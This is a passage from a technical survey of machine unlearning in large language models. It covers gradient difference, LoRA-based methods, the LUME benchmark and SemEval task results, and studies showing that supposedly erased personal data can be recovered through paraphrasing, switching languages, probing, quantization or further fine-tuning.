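A more direct remedy is to keep training on text the model should remember. With a forget set $F$ and a retain set $R$, the method called gradient difference minimizes

$$-L_F(\theta) + L_R(\theta),$$

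so each step raises the loss on $F$ and lowers it on $R$. Yao, Chien and colleagues (2024), in the ACL paper *Machine Unlearning of Pre-trained Large Language Models*, tested this and six other methods on Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Their forget sets were far larger than Jang's, at 500 scientific papers, 2,000 code files and 100 books. They couldn't afford to retrain the model without these texts, so they estimated how a retrained model would do on them from how the original model did on unseen text of the same kind.

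In the version submitted for review, the original model predicted 55.3% of the tokens in the books correctly, and the estimate for a retrained model was 50.7%. Plain gradient ascent lowered accuracy to 52.5%. Adding a retain set of similar books lowered it to 50.1%, and the AUC of a membership inference attack fell from 0.74 to 0.56. Average performance on general benchmarks dropped by about a point. For the code files, adding a retain set of similar code cut the model's score on a programming test from 16.5% to 2.4%, while plain gradient ascent left it at 14.6%. So a retain set does not guarantee that related skills survive. Yao and colleagues recommend it mainly because it makes the results less sensitive to the exact settings. The original model predicted the scientific papers almost no better than unseen ones, so there was very little to unlearn.

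Gradient difference still leaves the question of how much weight each objective should get. If the forget gradient is ten times as long as the retain gradient, the combined step mostly follows the forget gradient. Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, later a NAACL 2025 paper, scale both to length 1 before subtracting:

$$g = \frac{g_R}{\lVert g_R \rVert} - \frac{g_F}{\lVert g_F \rVert}.$$

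If $\phi$ is the angle between the two gradients, then $g_R \cdot g = \lVert g_R \rVert (1 - \cos\phi)$, which is never negative, and $g_F \cdot g = -\lVert g_F \rVert (1 - \cos\phi)$, which is never positive. A small enough step against $g$ therefore improves the model on the retain set and worsens it on the forget set, unless the gradients point in exactly the same direction. The method also resets the step size every ten steps by measuring the retain loss slightly ahead of and behind the current position and fitting a parabola.

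On questions about invented authors, equal weighting made Llama 2 7B forget almost completely but cut its score on the retained authors from 1.00 to 0.32. Scaled gradients made it forget about as thoroughly but left that score at 0.72. Mistral 7B forgot hardly anything under equal weighting, so no single fixed weight would have suited both models, but the scaled version worked on both. On news articles, Llama 2 stopped reproducing the text but still scored 0.46 on questions about its content, down from 0.76. Bu and colleagues count this as success, though without a retrained model for comparison it is hard to know what the score should be. They caution that their method can't guarantee complete removal.

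Other methods are more selective about which words to forget. In "write to milves84@example.org", only the address is private, and lowering the probability of "to" damages the model for no benefit. In *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, Koh, Baek and colleagues weight each token by entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about what comes next. They reason that function words are easy to predict, while informative words have many plausible alternatives. But a thoroughly memorized address is also easy to predict, so entropy might miss some of the tokens that matter most for privacy. PALU, an ACL 2026 method, also acts on selected tokens.

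*LUNE* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, Findings of ACL) leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small add-on matrices. This is LoRA, the technique that Marek and colleagues used for adaptation. For a weight matrix $W_0$, the adapted model uses $W_0 + AB^\top$, where $A$ and $B$ have few columns. If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and $A$ and $B$ have eight columns each, $A$ and $B$ together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in $W_0$.

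LUNE trains the add-on by ordinary gradient descent on "negative examples", answers that contradict the fact to be forgotten. For the question "What is the capital of France?", the training answer might be "The capital of France is Lyon" or "The capital of France is not Paris". This loss can't fall below zero, so it avoids the runaway behaviour of gradient ascent. Liu and colleagues report results comparable to full fine-tuning with about a tenth of the computation. Each training step still runs through the whole model, so the reduction comes from smaller updates, less data and fewer passes.

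The approach suits outdated facts better than private ones. Training a model to write "Marta's address is not milves84@example.org" would teach it to print her address, and an invented substitute might belong to someone else. A developer can also remove the add-on and get the original model back, which Liu and colleagues present as an advantage. For a person who has asked for erasure, this is a serious drawback, because the original parameters still hold whatever they had memorized.

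### A common test

These papers use different models, data and measures, which makes their results hard to compare. *LUME* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025, Findings of EMNLP) introduced a shared benchmark of 1,387 short documents, about half to forget and half to retain. The documents are 393 machine-written stories, 405 biographies of invented people with fake contact details and US Social Security numbers, and 589 real biographies from Wikipedia. The researchers fine-tuned two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, until they had memorized all the documents. The benchmark tests whether an unlearned model can complete the documents, answer questions about them, resist membership inference and still do well on MMLU, a general knowledge exam.

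None of the four standard methods the team tried could make the 7B model forget one half while keeping the other. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and a variant that penalizes drift from the original model all drove scores on both halves to zero at some point, though gradient difference later recovered some of the retain set. Negative preference optimization did less damage, but membership inference still worked well after ten passes. Under gradient difference, the attack's AUC eventually fell below 0.5, which is also a leak because an attacker can reverse the guesses.

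Every invented person in the benchmark has an email address of the form firstname_lastname@me.com. A model retrained on the retain set alone could learn this pattern and correctly guess the addresses in the forget set, so zero is the wrong target score for email addresses.

LUME was also the basis of a competition at SemEval, an annual series of shared tasks in language processing. In *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025), 24 teams submitted code, which the organisers ran on forget and retain sets the teams had never seen. If the organisers had released the data, a team could have trained a fresh model on the retain set and passed it off as unlearned. The final score averages three numbers: a combined score for forgetting and retention, a membership inference score of $1 - 2\,\lvert \text{AUC} - 0.5 \rvert$, and MMLU accuracy. These were the top five teams on the 7B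 model.

| Team | Forgetting and retention | Membership inference | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 |
| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.376 |
| ishumei-Chinchunmei | 0.496 | 0.000 | 0.481 | 0.326 |

AILS-NTUA won with gradient difference and LoRA, mixing small portions of the forget set with a much larger share of retained text. It also came first on the 1B model. Another team, SHA256, scored slightly higher on the 7B model, at 0.711, but its MMLU accuracy fell to 0.275, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing on four-option questions. The organisers required at least 0.371, three quarters of the original model's accuracy, so they disqualified the entry, which would otherwise have won.

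ZJUKLAB merged two models unlearned with different settings, to balance forgetting too much against forgetting too little. Its membership inference score of 0.048 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.98 or 0.02. Ramakrishna and colleagues take the low score as a sign that some of the information remained in the parameters, but the formula gives the same score to a model that has forgotten too much. The team's paper, *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), warns that membership inference and text-overlap scores are not enough to show that unlearning has succeeded.

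## Does unlearned information really leave the model?

Researchers hold unlearning to two standards. One is non-disclosure, which requires only that the model stop producing the text. The other is equivalence to retraining, which requires that nobody can tell the unlearned model from the retrained reference model. Jang and colleagues' forgetting rule, which uses only the model's predictions, tests for non-disclosure.

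### Which standard deserves the name?

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in the position paper *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, published at ICML, would reserve the word "unlearning" for equivalence to retraining. Training involves chance, so retraining without the forget set could produce any of a range of models. Let $\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$ be the distribution of those models and $\mathcal{L}(\Theta')$ the distribution of models that the unlearning method produces. The method succeeds if

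$$\operatorname{Dist}(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)) \le \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a tolerance and Dist can compare either parameters or behaviour. By this definition, gradient ascent and negative preference optimization don't count as unlearning unless someone shows that they come close to retraining. Yoon and colleagues call them suppression.

Their main argument is that training data can affect a model in ways unrelated to copying. Suppose a developer trains a model on a competitor's maths solutions without permission and then has to remove them. If the model refuses to repeat the solutions but still solves new problems better than it would have without them, it meets the non-disclosure standard while keeping the benefit of the data.

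The standards can also conflict in the other direction. If Marta's address appears on a page outside the forget set, a retrained model may still produce it. An unlearned model that did the same would meet the standard of equivalence to retraining, even though it still revealed her address. Yoon and colleagues accept this, and say that anyone who wants the model never to output the address is asking for a policy on outputs.

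The practical argument for non-disclosure is that exposure is often the main risk, and retraining a large model just to check a deletion is too expensive. Yoon and colleagues reply that developers can use a substitute reference, such as a checkpoint from before the model saw the forget set, or call their result non-disclosure. They would also accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if each paper said which guarantee it meant.

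Non-disclosure would be enough for Marta if no way of questioning or altering the model could recover the information. Some methods clearly fail this test. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that instructing a model not to answer, or changing how it chooses tokens, leaves its parameters unchanged. Anyone who has the model can drop the instruction and get the information back. The paper concludes that such methods don't satisfy the right to erasure. Methods that change the parameters are harder to judge.

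### Asking the question another way

The German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in Rantzau. If an unlearned model gives his birthplace as Berlin, it may have lost the fact, or it may still hold the fact but rank another answer above it. In their EMNLP paper *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) call the second case obfuscation and argue that a model that has lost a fact should be as uncertain about it as a model never trained on it. Obfuscation only moves probability from the true answer to a few wrong answers, so a question that rules out those answers may recover the true one.

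They therefore also asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether Wattenbach was born in Rantzau, and multiple-choice questions. Obfuscation methods often failed on these. One such method, which trains the model on passages about other people with the target's name swapped in, also damaged related knowledge, and the model then placed the village of Rantzau in New York State.

Sun and colleagues' own method trains the model on several hundred multiple-choice questions about a person, so that it gives every option equal probability while keeping its original answers about other people. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92.72% of open-ended questions about ten people from Wikipedia. But the team had adjusted the learning rate until the model refused to describe the person, so the high refusal rate is partly a result of that tuning. The team also used the same kind of multiple-choice question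 for training and testing. Yoon and colleagues would class refusal as a change of behaviour, which does not by itself show that the model has lost the fact.

In the ACL paper *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested 15 unlearning methods and found that the models could still recall paraphrased answers. Their alternative, PERMU, lowers the probability of all the tokens associated with an answer, instead of one wording. They tested it on models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, using questions that were reworded, reversed the relation, swapped the subject or needed one further step of reasoning. They report improvements of up to 50.40% in forgetting the target data and 40.73% in forgetting related knowledge. An earlier version of the paper (2025) shows smaller gains on another measure, with PERMU cutting the probability of rephrased answers by at most 4.1% on the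 original questions and 9.4% on reworded ones. These tests cover changes to the question, not to the model.

Switching languages can also bring a fact back. In *Knowledge Beyond Language*, another ACL paper, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 19 facts about each of 200 invented people in eight languages, then applied unlearning to some of the facts in all eight. They took the facts that the model got wrong in one language and counted how many it still got right in another. The table gives averages for negative preference optimization.

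| Share of facts to forget | Still correct in another of the eight languages | Still correct in Spanish or Afrikaans |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 10% |
| 3% | 37% | 12% |
| 5% | 31% | 15% |

The model was not trained on these facts in Spanish or Afrikaans, so they must have carried over from the other languages. English was the most reliable language to test in. When 3% of the facts were to be forgotten, 17% of those missing in English survived in another language, compared with 44% of those missing in Hebrew or Tamil. The score's weakness is that it counts any fact the model gets wrong in the first language, even one it never learned there. Some correct answers may also be guesses. Still, users need no special access to switch languages, so this persistence matters even to someone who asks only for non-disclosure.

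### Looking inside the model

A model's last layer turns an internal state, a long list of numbers, into a score for every token. Researchers can apply the same layer to a vector taken from the model's parameters and see which tokens score highest. If those tokens include "wand", "Hogwarts" and "Dumbledore", the vector presumably encodes something about Harry Potter.

*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) used this technique to find "concept vectors" in two open models. Its benchmark covers 285 concepts, according to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025). Existing unlearning methods barely changed the vectors and mostly suppressed their effect while the model was running. Disabling the vectors directly made the model lose the knowledge and become harder to attack. This is causal evidence that the model was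 using the vectors that unlearning had left in place.

The result may not extend to personal data. A famous concept may have its own recognisable vector, but an address that appears on a few pages may not. Huang, Yang and Potts found that verbatim memorization draws on a model's general language ability, which suggests that a memorized passage may not be stored in one place.

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, an EACL paper, looked at internal states instead of parameters. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state as it processes a text and judge whether the text belongs to the forget set. Their measure of residual knowledge is the information about this label that probes can read both before and after unlearning. Let $Y$ be the label, $B$ and $U$ the internal states before and after unlearning,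 and $f_1$ and $f_2$ two probes that must agree with each other. Then

$$I_\cap = H(Y) - \min_{f_1, f_2} \tfrac{1}{2}\left[H_{f_1}(Y \mid B) + H_{f_2}(Y \mid U)\right].$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before looking at the model, and the other terms are the probes' prediction errors. If half the texts are in the forget set, $I_\cap$ ranges from 0 bits, when the probes do no better than chance, to 1 bit, when they are always right.

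Goel and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about invented authors and then unlearned some of those facts, the forget set. The table gives their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Forget quality measures how closely the model's outputs match those of a retrained model. The RMU method scrambles the model's internal states on the forget set.

| Method | Forget quality | Residual knowledge (bits) |
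|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Retrained model | 1.00 | 0.002 |

The two measures don't always agree. On Gemma, another open model, negative preference optimization had better forget quality than RMU (0.73 against 0.56) but also more residual knowledge (0.23 bits against 0.07). So even a comparison with a retrained model can miss residual knowledge if it covers only outputs.

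But the probes detect only whether a text was in the forget set, so a probe might recognise a question about Marta without revealing her address. Unlearning might also leave a mark, for example by making the forgotten texts unusually improbable, and the measure could count that mark as residual knowledge. Goel and colleagues' stronger evidence is that the measure correlates with how well attacks restore forgotten information. For attacks that fine-tune the Llama model, the correlation was 0.60, compared with 0.41 for a standard membership inference score.

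They also suggest having the model decline any question that both probes flag. This raised RMU's forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83, but it makes the model withhold answers without changing its parameters.

### Storing the weights at lower precision

Developers often compress a finished model by storing its weights, the numbers that make up most of its parameters, at lower precision. This is called quantization. A simple version rounds each weight $w$ to the nearest multiple of a step $\Delta$:

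$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \operatorname{round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1} - 1},$$

where $N$ is the number of bits per weight and the maximum is over a block of weights. If the largest weight in the block is 0.7, four bits give a step of 0.1. Suppose unlearning has moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.34. Both values round to 0.3, so the update vanishes. At eight bits the step is about 0.0055, and the two values stay distinct.

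Real unlearning updates are much smaller than the step between four-bit values. *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) measured them in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model after unlearning with gradient difference. About 83% of the weights had not changed, and the average change was 0.00003, compared with a four-bit step of about 0.27. After rounding to four bits, more than 99.9% of the weights had the same value as in the original model.

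Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, tested quantization on models that had unlearned BBC news articles. At full precision, the unlearned models kept on average about 13% of the original model's knowledge of the articles. When their weights were rounded to four bits, they kept about 54%. Rounding adds no information about the articles, so this is strong evidence that the information had stayed in the model. Recovering it doesn't require an attacker, since a developer could undo the unlearning just by compressing the model for release.

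Both papers propose remedies and test them against four-bit quantization. Mishra and Mehreen penalize the model unless its outputs on the forget set differ from the original model's by a specified margin. They report that forgetting then survives quantization on news, books and Twitter misinformation. They argue that the margin guarantees large enough changes in the weights, but this doesn't follow, because many tiny weight changes can add up to a large change in output.

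Wang and colleagues round the most sensitive weights during unlearning, so that the process accounts for later rounding of the model. They also update only the layers that matter most for forgetting. The table shows their results for gradient difference on the news articles, with all scores out of 100.

| Version of the model | Word overlap with forgotten articles | Knowledge of forgotten articles | Knowledge of retained articles |
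|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.0 | 28.9 | 34.2 |
| Four bits | 25.0 | 50.1 | 47.7 |
| Four bits, with the remedy | 21.1 | 28.3 | 32.8 |

The remedy keeps knowledge of the forgotten articles low, but knowledge of the retained articles also falls, by 15 points compared with 22 for the forgotten ones. Part of the apparent gain may therefore be a general loss of knowledge. The word overlap is harder to interpret, because even a model that had never seen the articles would produce some of the same words.

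### Training the model a little more

In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether brief further fine-tuning restores unlearned personal details. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on news and on contact details from the Enron emails, then applied 19 variants of unlearning methods to a fifth of the contact details. The table shows how often the models gave the correct detail and how they scored on questions about the news.

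| Model | Asked directly | After further fine-tuning | News score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.53% | 60.60% | 27.35 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.49% | 54.27% | 26.71 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.49% | 56.83% | 23.78 |
| RMU | 0.00% | 18.32% | 8.35 |
| Retrained without the details | 0.02% | 13.14% | 26.69 |

The retrained model is the key comparison because it had no fine-tuning on the Enron details before the test. Its 13% therefore shows how much the test itself can produce by teaching the model the details or helping it guess them. The gradient ascent model ended far above that, but it received ten passes of further fine-tuning, compared with three for the retrained model. The negative preference optimization model also received three passes and still reached 57%. The RMU model came closest to the retrained model but lost most of its ability to answer questions about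 the news.

Some unlearning methods failed even when the model's parameters weren't changed afterwards. A model trained to prefer a substitute answer revealed none of the details in response to direct questions, but revealed 31% of them when the prompt included a few examples.

Unlearning also affected details it did not target. After gradient ascent on a fifth of the details, the model gave the rest only 0.43% of the time, and further fine-tuning brought them back just as easily. Chen and colleagues found that a detail was more likely to be suppressed if its gradient resembled those of the targeted ones, with a correlation of 0.73. Whether its owner had exchanged emails with the targeted people made no difference. They see this as forgetting that spreads through the model. But every question used the same template, so the model may have stopped answering questions of that form. This would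 fit Jang and colleagues' results, in which gradient ascent may also have suppressed a whole type of text.

Chen and colleagues' own method pulls the model's later internal states back towards those of the model before it learned the details. This cut recovery to 30–34% with no loss on the news questions. The method needs a copy of the model that never saw the private data, so it offers little help with anything learned in pretraining.

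### When the test supplies the answer

A strong enough search can make a model produce almost anything. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, Findings of EMNLP 2025) examines attacks that add soft tokens to a prompt. Soft tokens are lists of numbers that take the place of words, and the attacker adjusts them until the model outputs a chosen text. (The first author, Haokun Chen, is not the Xiaoyi Chen of *PrivUn*.)

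The team tested the attack on facts about invented authors. Llama 2 needed an average of 3.07 soft tokens to produce facts it had never seen, 2.95 after fine-tuning on them, and 3.06 to 3.40 after unlearning, depending on which of seven methods was used. None of these differences was statistically significant. A single soft token was enough to produce 150 random characters, which the model could hardly have memorized. Since the attacker has to know the text in advance, the attack may be supplying the information rather than extracting it from the model.

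This objection applies to any test that gives the model information about the answer. Researchers can address it by running the same test on a model that never saw the data. Fine-tuning tests need this control, and *PrivUn* has one. Goel and colleagues' probes also meet the objection, since they found almost nothing in retrained models. The objection doesn't apply to quantization, which uses no information about the forgotten text. Haokun Chen and colleagues accept that simple paraphrasing or further fine-tuning breaks many unlearning methods. They object only to treating a successful soft-token attack as proof that the information is still in the model.

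### Facts learned in pretraining

Many of these experiments first add facts by fine-tuning and then try to remove them. This makes it easy to retrain a reference model, because the researchers only have to repeat the fine-tuning. But Marta's address would usually enter a model during pretraining.

*Anatomy of Unlearning* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026, Findings of ACL) compares unlearning facts directly from a pretrained model with unlearning them after first fine-tuning the model on those facts. It uses DUAL, a benchmark of 28,600 facts from the public database Wikidata, each labelled by how well known it is. Direct unlearning was unstable, and the model tended either to relearn the facts or to lose much of its other knowledge. Fine-tuning first made forgetting smoother, and the model kept 10–50% more of what it was meant to retain.

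If this holds generally, experiments on facts that researchers planted themselves make unlearning look easier than it would be for most personal data on the web. It also suggests an awkward remedy, in which a developer would train the model on Marta's address again before trying to remove it.
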